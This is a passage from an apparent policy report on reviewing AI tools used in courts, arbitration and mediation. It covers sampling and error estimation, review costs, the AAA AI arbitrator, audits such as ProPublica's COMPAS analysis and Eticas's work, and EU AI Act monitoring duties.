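The formula gives unstable estimates when the checker is very weak. If a checker catches 20% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, the denominator is only 10 percentage points, so a one-point change in the reported rate moves the estimated error rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of error, and concludes that a reported rate near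 zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. A court that wants to save money with an automatic checker therefore still needs people to read some of the outputs the checker passed.

Planted errors must also resemble real ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction gives wrong results when reviewers' error rates in the test differ from those in real work. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted false quotations but only 40% of the omissions in real drafts. If they report omissions in 1.4% of drafts, correcting for a 70% catch rate gives 2%, but the true rate is 3.5%.

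If two people read the same outputs independently, the real errors they find can be used to estimate how many they missed. Suppose each finds 14 errors, and ten of these are the same. The second reader found ten of the first reader's 14, so the second reader seems to catch about 71% of errors, and there are probably about 20 in total (14 divided by 0.71). Together the readers found 18, so they probably missed about two. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors.

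### What the review would cost

People at the NIST workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost. Suppose a court pays $100 an hour for a reviewer, who takes five minutes to recalculate a risk score, 15 minutes to check a translated passage and 45 minutes to check a draft ruling against the file. Suppose also that second readings and planted errors add a fifth to these times.

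| Task | Checked each month | Hours a month | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating risk scores | 400 | 40 | $48,000 |
| Checking translated passages | 100 | 30 | $36,000 |
| Checking draft rulings | 100 | 90 | $108,000 |
| Checking draft rulings | 400 | 360 | $432,000 |

The smaller review of draft rulings would add about a third to the roughly $314,000 LAist reports for the Los Angeles drafting contract, and the larger one would cost more than the tool. Even the smaller review would cost nearly 11 times as much as Riverside County's $10,000 agreement. So the objection that continuous review costs too much is right for some courts, at least if each works alone.

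The comparison is less discouraging for a court that uses the tool heavily, because the sample doesn't need to grow with the caseload. If the tool saves an hour on each of 1,000 drafts a month, the smaller review uses 90 of the 1,000 hours saved. If the court produces only 90 drafts a month, checking all of them would use 81 of the 90 hours saved.

Whether the larger sample is worth paying for depends on how much harm an error does. In the court with 1,000 drafts a month, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% adds 20 seriously flawed drafts every month. About 95 of these extra drafts would accumulate before the alarm with the smaller sample, and about 27 with the larger one. If this happened once a year, the court would spend an extra $324,000 to avoid about 67 flawed drafts, or roughly $4,800 each. That seems worth paying for rulings on whether people lose their homes, but too much for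 rulings on whether a lawyer gets another week to file. The judge would also catch some of the errors without the review, so the cost of each error that the review prevents would be higher.

Small courts could share the work. If ten courts use the same version of a tool and each checks 40 drafts a month, together they have a sample of 400. They would soon notice a bad update, but they might miss a problem in only one courthouse, such as clerks who upload incomplete files.

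For some tools, the main constraint is qualified reviewers' time rather than money. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), a presentation by two senior Orange County court officials, lists limited interpreter resources among the reasons for building the translation tool. Certified translators who review its output have less time to translate other documents. At 30 hours a month, though, the review is a small part of one person's job.

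### Who has to act

Before a court starts collecting figures, it should decide who responds to an alarm. The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies*, written for police in England and Wales, is a useful model. It advises forces to appoint a product manager for each tool and to set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting and retraining. The force must also refer the tool back to its ethics committee. Chief constables remain responsible for the technology they authorise.

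In a court, the head of the review team could have a few days to confirm that the errors are real and look for a common cause. The person who approved the tool, usually the presiding judge or the court's chief executive, should then have to restrict it, suspend it or give written reasons for keeping it in use. The vendor can explain and repair the fault but shouldn't decide whether the court keeps using the tool in the meantime, because the vendor loses money if the court stops.

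After one alarm, it is better to restrict the tool to low-risk work and check a second sample within days than to wait for a second alarm before doing anything. With 400 outputs a month, stopping the tool only if a fresh sample also crosses the limit would cut the chance of wrongly stopping a sound tool from 3.3% to 0.1%. But if the tool's error rate had doubled, the chance of stopping it would also fall, from 73% to 53%.

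Stopping a tool can also cause harm if staff have forgotten how to work without it. The College of Policing tells police forces to prepare contingency plans and work out which other systems a shutdown would affect. A court has to decide who will review past cases. If the smaller sample takes nearly five months to detect a fault and the court produces 1,000 drafts a month, almost 5,000 drafts may need another look, starting with those that led to an eviction or a jail term.

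Some errors should trigger action after a single case. If a draft order to detain someone relies on a witness who doesn't exist, the judge should report it that day, and the court should check whether the tool has invented witnesses in other cases.

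## What can be measured in mediation and other private dispute services

A reviewer can check the case file to prove that a draft order relies on an invented witness. There is rarely such a clear test in mediation, so reviewers have to use indirect measures, and a badly run service can score well on most of them.

### Why mediation is harder to review

Suppose two neighbours settle a $3,000 claim over a fence for $1,200 and an apology. Nobody can say that $1,900 would have been the correct figure, since the claimant may have cared more about the apology. The agreement doesn't record why they chose those terms, and their talks are usually confidential. An appeal court will review the deal only if one of them challenges it.

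The provider's income can also create a conflict of interest. A platform that charges by the case has a reason to keep a company happy if the company names it in standard contracts. That company sends it a steady supply of disputes, while the customer or employee on the other side may use it only once. *AI and Online Dispute Resolution* (Rule, 2026), a set of lecture slides, includes perverse incentives among the ethical issues for people who design these platforms.

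### What the usual measures show

The settlement rate is easy to measure, but a platform can raise it by pressuring people to settle. It could exaggerate how slow and expensive court would be, or send a reminder every few hours until someone gives in. The rate also depends on whom the platform counts. If 1,000 people start a case, 300 drop out partway and 600 settle, the platform can report a settlement rate of 60%, or 86% if it leaves out the people who dropped out.

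Services should keep a separate count of people who drop out, and phone a few of them to find out why. Some will have settled the dispute privately. Others may have found the questions too hard or had no computer, and those people are likely to do worse in court as well.

Speed helps someone who needs unpaid wages this month. But reviewers should include cases that don't settle when they measure it, because a mediation that fails after six weeks may have delayed the hearing by six weeks. In *The Pull of Unbiased AI Mediators* (2019), Draper argues that many court systems sort disputes into a few standard outcomes, and that they get faster by simplifying explanations and making it easier to agree. His criticism is fair, though he has an interest in making it because he runs a company that sells a different kind of platform.

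Reviewers can also check whether people keep their agreements, for example whether the money arrived within 90 days. A high compliance rate may only mean that the terms were easy to keep, as when a landlord who owes a $1,000 deposit agrees to pay $200 and does so on time.

Surveys can show whether people felt heard and had a chance to explain their side. They are much less useful for judging the settlement terms, because a person who doesn't know what a claim is worth can be happy with a bad deal. Reviewers should survey both sides and repeat the survey some months later, when people have had time to learn what others got.

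Understanding and free consent are harder to measure but matter more. Draper reports that legal aid technology specialists at a 2019 conference raised concerns that a person could accept a binding agreement at home while someone in the room threatened them, and that platforms could bury important obligations in terms nobody reads. A service can test understanding just before people sign by asking whether they can refuse, what would happen if they did and which claims they are giving up. Anyone who gets an answer wrong should hear an explanation before going further, so that the test protects people as well as measuring their understanding. A private phone call afterwards is a better way to ask about threats.

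The last measure compares the terms that different groups get in similar disputes. Suppose tenants with a lawyer recover 80% of the deposit they claim and tenants without one recover 60%. This doesn't prove the tool is unfair, because lawyers may choose stronger cases. But if the gap was 10 percentage points before the tool was in use, the court should find out why it grew.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal helps parties settle and decides the disputes that don't settle, so it can compare settlements with its own decisions on similar claims. A private platform that leaves unsettled disputes to the courts may never learn how they ended.

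### When more people settle for less

This invented example shows why reviewers need to know the settlement terms as well as the settlement rate. Each year, 1,000 workers bring small claims for unpaid wages. Before the employers' association introduces an AI mediation tool, half of them settle. Afterwards, 70% settle, and the average settlement falls from $4,000 to $3,400. The two right-hand columns give different explanations for the fall. All amounts are what workers receive after costs.

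| | Before the tool | After, if the tool pushes workers to accept less | After, if the extra settlements are weak claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that settle | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Average settlement | $4,000 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| Claims that go to a hearing | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Average result of a hearing | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,400 |
| Average for all 1,000 workers | $4,000 | $3,580 | $4,000 |

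In the middle column, workers lose a total of $420,000 while the tool's settlement rate rises by 20 percentage points. In the last column, nobody is worse off, because the 200 extra settlements come from weak claims that settle for the $1,900 each would have won at a hearing. These settlements lower the average settlement amount and leave stronger claims to go to hearings.

A reviewer who saw only the settlements couldn't tell these two cases apart. The average for all 1,000 workers differs between them, so the reviewer also needs the results of hearings, and has to count anyone who gave up as receiving nothing unless the reviewer finds out otherwise. Even then, the claims may have changed from one year to the next. Giving the tool to a random half of the workers would solve that problem. Some workers may also prefer $3,580 now to $4,000 in eight months, so it makes sense to look at time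 and money together.

### Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have tested language models as mediators mainly on laboratory tasks. *LLMediator* (2023) describes an early prototype that used GPT-4 to rewrite hostile messages and suggest what a mediator might say next. In one example, a tenant claims she told her landlord about a water leak five weeks ago, and he denies it. GPT-4 suggested there might have been a misunderstanding, then asked the tenant when and how she had told him and asked the landlord whether he could have missed the message. The reply is sensible but ignores the possibility that one of them is lying. The researchers called the results very promising and wanted a more thorough evaluation.

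Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Robots in the Middle*. They wrote 50 dispute scenarios and tested whether models could analyse the conversation, choose a suitable type of intervention and write the message. Evaluators then compared the models' work with that of human annotators, without knowing which was which, and rated the models' work better overall.

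This is good evidence that a model can write a message that sounds right. But nobody in the 50 scenarios had money at stake or could walk out, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the messages led to fair settlements. The model was compared with annotators working on a research dataset, and doing better than they did doesn't mean it would do better than an experienced mediator in a real dispute.

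*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) had models respond to simulated users in online arguments and found their abilities "promising yet uneven". Commercial models such as GPT and Claude did better than open-source ones, both at judging a conflict and at steering the people in it. Simulated users make it possible to run thousands of conversations cheaply, but they don't have the money worries or the fear of the other party that real people can bring to mediation. Newer models may well do better on all these tasks, but that wouldn't show how they perform with real people.

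Renee Jackson, who teaches negotiation at the University of New Hampshire, founded Dyspute.ai, a company that sells AI mediation. She told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that she gave the same invented dispute to 14 groups of students, seven with a human mediator and seven with an AI one, and that many of the students preferred the AI. She gave no figures for how many groups settled or on what terms, and with seven groups on each side, even a large difference could easily be chance.

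A proper field test would randomly assign people who agree to take part to either an AI mediator or a human one. Researchers would follow everyone, including those who drop out, and after six months record what each person had actually received.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone outside the courts decide their dispute. It ends in a written decision, called an award, so it is easier to review than mediation. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider, opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service now also takes commercial disputes, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. It handles only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses, and both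 sides must agree to use it.

The parties upload their arguments and evidence, and the software summarises them. Each side can correct the summaries. The software then analyses the main issues, takes feedback from a human arbitrator and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties never see the draft or the analysis behind it.

The association's website describes the software as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. But under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties agree to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's list, although a party can object. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. Once the arbitrator has issued it, the parties can ask for corrections only to clerical,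 typographical or calculation errors.

Much therefore depends on the arbitrator's review. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that automation bias could lead arbitrators to review the software's reasoning instead of working through the case themselves. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian court decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented case. Parties who never see the draft cannot compare it with the final award.

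The association can make that comparison. Travers Smith, a law firm, says parties would be interested to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The association could publish how often arbitrators change who wins and how much they change the amount awarded. These figures would be as ambiguous as a judge's override rate.

Having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's drafts would help reviewers interpret those drafts. This would be unusually simple to arrange here because the second arbitrator can see everything the first one saw. Human arbitrators sometimes disagree, so two of them should each decide some of the cases without the AI. It is reassuring if the AI's drafts differ from human decisions no more often than those two arbitrators' decisions differ from each other.

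### What the association discloses

The association says a lot about its checks but publishes few results. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and tested it with construction lawyers and arbitrators. *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an article on the association's website, describes continuous scoring of the tool's performance after launch, along with monitoring for deterioration and a process for sending problems to the responsible team. These checks are close to continuous review, but the article gives no scores or limits for acceptable performance, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool has ever fallen below the association's standard.

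The most useful public record is the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6, from July 2026, which list faults the association had found and fixed. One let arbitrators move on to the amounts in an award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another let the software use its analysis of the issues before that analysis was complete. The filing form had also selected a binding award by default, which is a serious fault in a service that depends on consent.

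Other faults had not yet been fixed. A case page sometimes wrongly indicated that the claimant hadn't submitted a position statement, which sets out their argument, and the analysis of the key issues sometimes failed to appear. The association invited users to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information, but parties can't see the issue analysis, so they may not know it is missing. The notes don't give the number of cases affected by any of these faults.

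The association deserves credit for publishing them. They also show why testing the quality of drafts isn't enough. Being excellent at correcting drafts is little help to an arbitrator if the software lets them skip a step or reports that one side made no argument.

The figures for savings are harder to interpret. In October 2025, before the tool launched, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited "early testing" as the source for 20% to 25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. The current website describes almost the same figures as "early results". *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. So the original figures can't have come from finished cases.

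Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports another of the association's claims, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save 40% to 50% of the time, about twice the saving in its other claim. Under the rules, parties who use all their allotted time would need at least nine weeks from filing to award, even without a counterclaim or an extension. The shorter times therefore seem to require parties to submit documents before their deadlines, unless the association starts counting days from some point after filing. To show what the AI contributes, the association would have to compare similar cases and report the parties' time separately from the software's and the arbitrator's.

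The move into commercial disputes makes new results more important, because good performance on construction claims doesn't show that the tool can handle a dispute over a software licence. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, lawyer Omer Er warns that a tool trained on past awards could also repeat past arbitrators' biases and overlook new legal arguments.

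### AI mediation platforms

Dyspute.ai's mediator, Adri, works without a human unless the organisation offering it chooses to step in. According to LawNext's interview with Jackson, each party answers questions in a chat and approves a summary for the other side to see. Adri makes the first settlement proposal. The parties accept or reject it and can explain why in confidence, with up to 15 proposals over seven days. The company charges $299 for a basic mediation and considers the service best for disputes under $25,000.

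Reviewers should look closely at that first proposal, because it could anchor the talks and the same software supplies it in every case. If Adri regularly starts too low for employees, the pattern could affect hundreds of settlements. The platform keeps a history of its proposals, so a reviewer could compare the first figure with the final terms and with what claimants won in similar cases elsewhere.

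The confidential feedback carries a less obvious risk. An employee might claim $10,000 and tell Adri privately that she would take $6,000. If the next proposal drops from $8,000 to $6,000 as a result, the remark has cost her $2,000, even though Adri never revealed it. Reviewers can test for this by repeatedly running simulated disputes that are identical except for the private remark.

Adri can also rewrite angry messages to remove the hostility and keep the facts. A reviewer should compare some of the originals with the rewrites, because a tool that softens "he threatened me again last night" could remove the most important fact in the dispute.

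Jackson says the company has trained Adri to avoid bias and told it to ignore demographic and socioeconomic information. An instruction like this still needs testing, because a model can respond to clues to that information, such as someone's spelling or address. The interview includes no results on settlements, fairness or errors. The company completely rebuilt the platform after its 2025 trial version, so even good results from the old version would be weak evidence about the new one.

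Consent is also a problem when a contract names the mediator in advance. The company 9to5 Docs has made Dyspute.ai the default mediator in its legal agreements for start-ups, and someone who signs one on joining a company may not think about mediation until a dispute starts. A review should therefore compare people who chose the platform after their dispute began with people whose contracts already named it. If the second group drops out more often or gets worse terms, the default may be harming them.

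### What professional standards ask for

Rule's slides list nine ethical standards for online mediators, including accountability, confidentiality, impartiality and transparency. For platform designers, he adds certifying and auditing systems, monitoring ongoing compliance and handling complaints. These are only headings, with no audit schedule, minimum sample or level of performance at which a platform should stop.

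The American Arbitration Association's guidance is more specific about individual cases. It requires arbitrators and lawyers to use independent judgment, check AI outputs against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. JAMS, a competing provider, has issued guidelines only on handling cases that involve AI systems. Rules for individual arbitrators, like a judge's duty to read each draft, don't provide a check on the system as a whole.

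A court that refers people to a private platform can use its contract with the platform to get the missing information. It could require the platform to report drop-outs and settlement terms as well as the number of settlements, give reviewers access to a random sample of cases, and announce each change of AI model. The European Union's AI Act may add legal duties for some of these services.

### Reviewing confidential talks

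Rule's list includes both accountability and confidentiality, and the two conflict. In its arbitration rules, for instance, the association promises to keep everything about a case confidential and makes no provision for outside reviewers. Mediators usually make similar promises. A provider can still arrange a useful review if it does so before the talks begin.

The simplest way to get access to mediation files for review is to ask people for permission. The request should be separate from the agreement to mediate, and people who refuse should get the same service. The provider should ask at the start, because people who are pleased with the result will be more willing to give permission afterwards. If only 60% give permission, reviewers should check whether the other 40% settle at similar rates and, where totals are available without opening individual files, on similar terms.

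Removing names helps but may not hide the parties' identities, because people in a small town would probably recognise a $41,300 dispute over the church roof. Reviewers can work with rounded amounts and read the files on the provider's system without taking copies. They should accept the same duty of confidentiality as the mediator and report only patterns across cases. The provider needs legal advice first, because in some places giving an outsider access might weaken the law's protection of the talks.

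Simulated disputes avoid most of these problems. Reviewers can run the same dispute twice, changing only a name or giving one party a lawyer, and see whether the tool's proposals differ. They can repeat all the simulations after every update. But simulations can't show how real people respond when they are frightened or short of money, so reviewers still need a sample of real cases.

Many mediators would object that recording makes people less candid. A manager might admit privately that she handled a dismissal badly, but not if she thought a stranger would read it. The objection is strong for in-person conversations, where review would create a record that wouldn't otherwise exist.

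The confidentiality objection to review is weaker for a text platform, which has already recorded everything. Adri's confidential feedback, for example, is also visible to any human mediator or administrator who monitors the case through the provider's dashboard. A reviewer would be one more reader, and for many checks would need to see only the tool's own proposals.

Still, one more reader may put some people off. A platform can test this by asking a random half of new users for permission to sample their talks and leaving the other half out of the sample. If the first group writes less, reveals fewer private limits or settles less often, the objection is right, at least for that platform, and reviewers should rely more on simulated disputes and on interviews after the case closes.

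## Who audits deployed tools, and how the work has been organised

A private mediation platform can choose its own reviewers, but a court has to reconcile two kinds of independence. Auditors need to be independent of the court, because someone who works for a presiding judge may hesitate to report that a tool the judge chose is harming people. The court also needs to be independent of the executive, which is a party to many of its cases. Inspectors from a justice ministry are independent of the court but may threaten its independence from the executive. A committee of judges avoids that threat but may be too close to the court.

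### Auditing the tool without supervising the judge

Auditors can often examine a tool without examining a judge's reasoning. They can recalculate 1,000 risk scores using the answers that staff entered, the formula and the software, without knowing the judge's opinion of any score. They need the judges' decisions, but not their names, to find out whether judges follow the scores too readily. Drafting tools are harder to audit this way because the questions a judge types into them can reveal the judge's reasoning.

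Another safeguard is to let auditors publish their findings but leave the decision about the tool to the judiciary. This protects independence, but the judiciary might ignore the report. Judges could also hire outside auditors and promise in advance to publish whatever the auditors find. A court might then drop an auditor who criticised it, so a single long appointment would be better than a yearly renewable contract.

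*Article 74* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires member states to give the supervision of AI in the justice system to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. The supervisor's work may "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities". It could presumably order a company to repair a faulty drafting tool, but it is less clear whether it could order a court to stop using the tool while judges are writing judgments with it.

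| Auditor | Who pays | What they can usually see | What they publish | Can they stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectorate | The state | Code, documents and staff | Usually a full report | Usually only by persuading the deployer |
| Court of audit | The state | Government records | A report to parliament | No |
| The judiciary's own body | The courts | Court records, but not always the provider's software | Whatever the judiciary chooses | Yes |
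| The provider | The provider, from sales | Its own software, plus any cases the court shares | Often very little | Yes, by withdrawing it |
| Journalists, researchers and campaigners | Grants, donations or readers | Public records and the tool's outputs | Usually everything they find | No |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* sorts auditors by access. White-box auditors can inspect a system's inner workings, black-box auditors can only compare its inputs with its outputs, and grey-box auditors have an intermediate level of access. A provider's engineers know the software best, but outside researchers and users often notice failures that don't occur in controlled tests. A court therefore has good reason to use more than one kind of auditor.

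### Inspectorates and courts of audit

The Dutch inspection of OxRec is the best example of a government audit with full access, since the inspectors found the swapped formulas by reading the code. It also avoided most of the problem of judicial independence, because the inspectors examined the probation services that advise judges, not the judges. But the services decided when to stop using the tool, and they took seven months.

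A court of audit, which checks government spending and management for parliament, can review the same problem repeatedly. The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, reports on the justice ministry every year. Its latest report, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), has a section on iTrechter, an algorithm the police use. The auditors also list the ministry's shortcomings, grade them as ordinary or serious, and record each year whether the minister has made progress.

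This persistence has had mixed results. In the previous year's audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer reported that some final criminal judgments were in the wrong person's name. The minister acted quickly, and the auditors have now lowered the problem's grade from serious to ordinary. But they have published 39 reports since 2012 on problems in the criminal justice system, and cases still take too long. Neither problem involved AI, but together they suggest that yearly reports work well when a minister is willing to act, and much less well when the remedy needs several organisations to cooperate.

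### Brazil's council and California's rule

Judges can avoid executive supervision by auditing the tools themselves. Brazil's National Council of Justice is well placed to do this because it oversees the courts and its 15 members, most of them judges, also include prosecutors, lawyers and citizens.

The council's Resolution 615, adopted in March 2025, sorts court uses of AI by risk and sets up a national committee to oversee them. It requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk systems. Judges can choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record that use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

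This is a sensible compromise. Most Brazilian judges who use AI say they never disclose it, so without the automatic record an auditor would have no complete list of decisions to sample. The record may still miss a judge who uses a chatbot on a personal account. The council's survey of judges can't show how many errors get through.

The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, took a lighter approach. Its rule 10.430 required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. The policy must protect confidential information, prohibit unlawful discrimination, and require people to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to disclose when AI has produced an entire public document. The rule covers court staff and judges' administrative work, and a separate standard covers judges when they decide cases.

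Rule 10.430 doesn't require courts to sample outputs, count errors or hire an auditor. A court can therefore comply fully without knowing how often its tool is wrong. Los Angeles officials have promised an independent review of AI-assisted orders, which the rule doesn't require.

### What providers keep from their customers

Providers have the best access to their own software and the strongest reason to keep bad results private. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes how this affected a public employment service in Barcelona, which uses commercial software much as a court might. Its staff search for candidates on a platform called TalentClue, then choose a shortlist for the employer.

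The company did not tell the service or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests. The platform also kept no record of the people it left out of each search. A court that uses a research tool could easily have the same problem. Reviewers can check the cases in a draft, but they can't tell which relevant cases the software found and rejected unless it keeps a record of them.

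A court has the most power to get this information before it signs the contract. The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts*, a set of checklists linked to a United Nations Development Programme report, advises courts to tell vendors at the start what they will need, including performance logs, test results, and documents describing the model and its data. The list also includes measurements of how the court performed before it had the tool, which nobody can collect afterwards.

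### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Outsiders can publish findings that a court or company would prefer to keep private, if they can get the data. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its journalists never saw the formula, but they matched the scores with later criminal records and published an analysis of more than 7,000 people in May 2016.

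| Result over two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among people who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among people rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, emphasised results like those in the last row to argue that the scores were calibrated.

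Both sides had the arithmetic right. Suppose 60% of people rated high risk and 30% of people rated low risk reoffend, whatever their race. In one group of 1,000 people, the tool rates 600 as high risk, and 240 of them don't reoffend. Another 280 of the 400 people rated low risk don't reoffend either. So 240 of the 520 people who don't reoffend, or 46%, had a high rating. In another group of 1,000, the tool rates only 300 as high risk, and 120 of the 610 people who don't reoffend, or 20%, had a high rating. People with a high rating are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to have a high rating if they belong to the first group.

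*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* reports that researchers tested both sides' claims in this disagreement with AVOIR, a fairness-checking program, and confirmed each one under that side's own definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the disagreement, so a court has to choose which errors it most wants to avoid before an audit begins. If judges use the score to detain people, there is a strong case for giving most weight to people wrongly rated high risk.

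The audit had some effect on the law. Two months later the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited it in the Loomis case, and COMPAS scores in that state must carry warnings, including one about possible racial disparities. ProPublica also released its data and code so other researchers could check the work and test new ideas. But ProPublica had no power to make anyone change the tool.

### Eticas in Catalonia and Barcelona

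In 2024 Eticas, an auditing organisation, published an audit of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons introduced in 2009. The tool's results can influence decisions about prison leave and parole. Eticas called its audit adversarial, meaning it did not depend on cooperation from the tool's owner. The auditors interviewed people who knew the system, including lawyers and former prisoners, and analysed data on risk levels and reoffending.

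Eticas concluded that prisoners often didn't know about RisCanvi, that staff had little training in how it weighs its risk factors, and that the scores might be neither fair nor reliable. The first finding matters because prisoners can't challenge a score they have never heard of. The finding about reliability is more tentative, because an auditor without full access may see that scores don't match risk factors as expected but can't easily tell whether the formula, the software or the staff's answers caused the mismatch. Like ProPublica, Eticas could only publish its findings and hope that officials would respond.

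For Eticas's Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell used the deployer's own records to analyse about 497,000 pairings of candidates and jobs from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with middling salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of men's rate. The overall gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have been misleading about the others.

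Even this audit was incomplete. Nearly a quarter of the records didn't give the person's gender. Its funding terms also restricted it to bias and fairness, so the auditors noted possible problems with privacy and governance but did not measure them. A court that pays for an audit can narrow it in the same way, so readers should check what the auditors were allowed to examine before relying on a good result.

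### Which court tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is the most detailed attempt to turn checks on deployed tools into legal duties. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending and AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples on its page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

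| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents and suggesting how they apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Searching and summarising published judgments | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Comparing a judge's finished draft with the file to find facts it doesn't address | Exempt, as an improvement to work a person has already done |
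| Transcribing a hearing | Not covered |
| Building a timeline from the evidence | Not covered |
| Answering website visitors' questions about procedure and deadlines | Not covered |

These categories depend on a tool's purpose, not on how much harm its mistakes could do. A chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline may cause her to lose her case, and a timeline that omits one telephone call could mislead a judge. The AI Act Service Desk acknowledges that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights, but leaves transcription outside the high-risk category. Courts should review transcription tools despite that classification.

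Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If one program extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision, the whole system is high-risk, even though fact extraction alone might be exempt. However, providers are the first to decide whether their own product qualifies for an exemption. They must document that decision, and national authorities can ask to see it.

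The rules for mediation are less certain. The Act covers AI that dispute-resolution bodies use in a similar way to judges, and Recital 61 limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. AI that drafts an arbitration award clearly fits. A mediation tool that suggests a settlement figure is harder to classify, because the signed agreement has legal effects but the provider could argue that the software only looks for terms both sides will accept and never applies the law. None of the Service Desk's examples involves mediation.

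### What providers and courts must do

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs for as long as people use it. The provider must follow a written plan and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This is close to continuous review, but the provider is reviewing its own system.

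Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court or service, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system in use. The deployer must normally keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a bad draft, but a probation service would have to keep its records much longer to test the calibration of predictions about reoffending over two years.

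A court might find that its drafting tool has invented a witness in a detention order. If the court has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. If this is a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the provider must also report it under Article 73, generally within 15 days of learning of it.

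This system would work well for an obvious error, like the one about the witness, but much less well for a slight bias towards landlords, which only routine monitoring would reveal. The Act doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how large a change should raise an alarm.

The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. This flexibility is reasonable for companies with very different products. But if two companies selling drafting tools define a serious error differently, courts won't be able to compare their figures.

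### When the duties begin

The July 2026 changes also delayed the main rules for court tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Tools in use before the new date get more time.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| First sold or put into use from December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in use, then significantly redesigned after that date | From the redesign |
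| Already in use and intended for public authorities, with no significant redesign | By August 2, 2030 |
| Already in use and intended only for private bodies, with no significant redesign | No fixed date |

Under the rule in the last row, a private mediation platform that launches in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid these duties indefinitely, even if its settlements bind thousands of people. A public court with a similar system would have to comply by August 2030.

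The delay can also apply to tools that a court hasn't bought yet. The European Parliament and Council explain that the delay depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. A court could buy a drafting tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the company had sold the same design to someone else before December 2027.

These exceptions give deployers and providers a reason not to change old designs. If a probation service retrains a poor formula in 2028, that might count as a significant change and bring all the duties into force immediately, whereas the service has until 2030 if it keeps the formula. Companies that sell tools based on language models have a similar reason to describe each update as minor. The authorities will have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new design.

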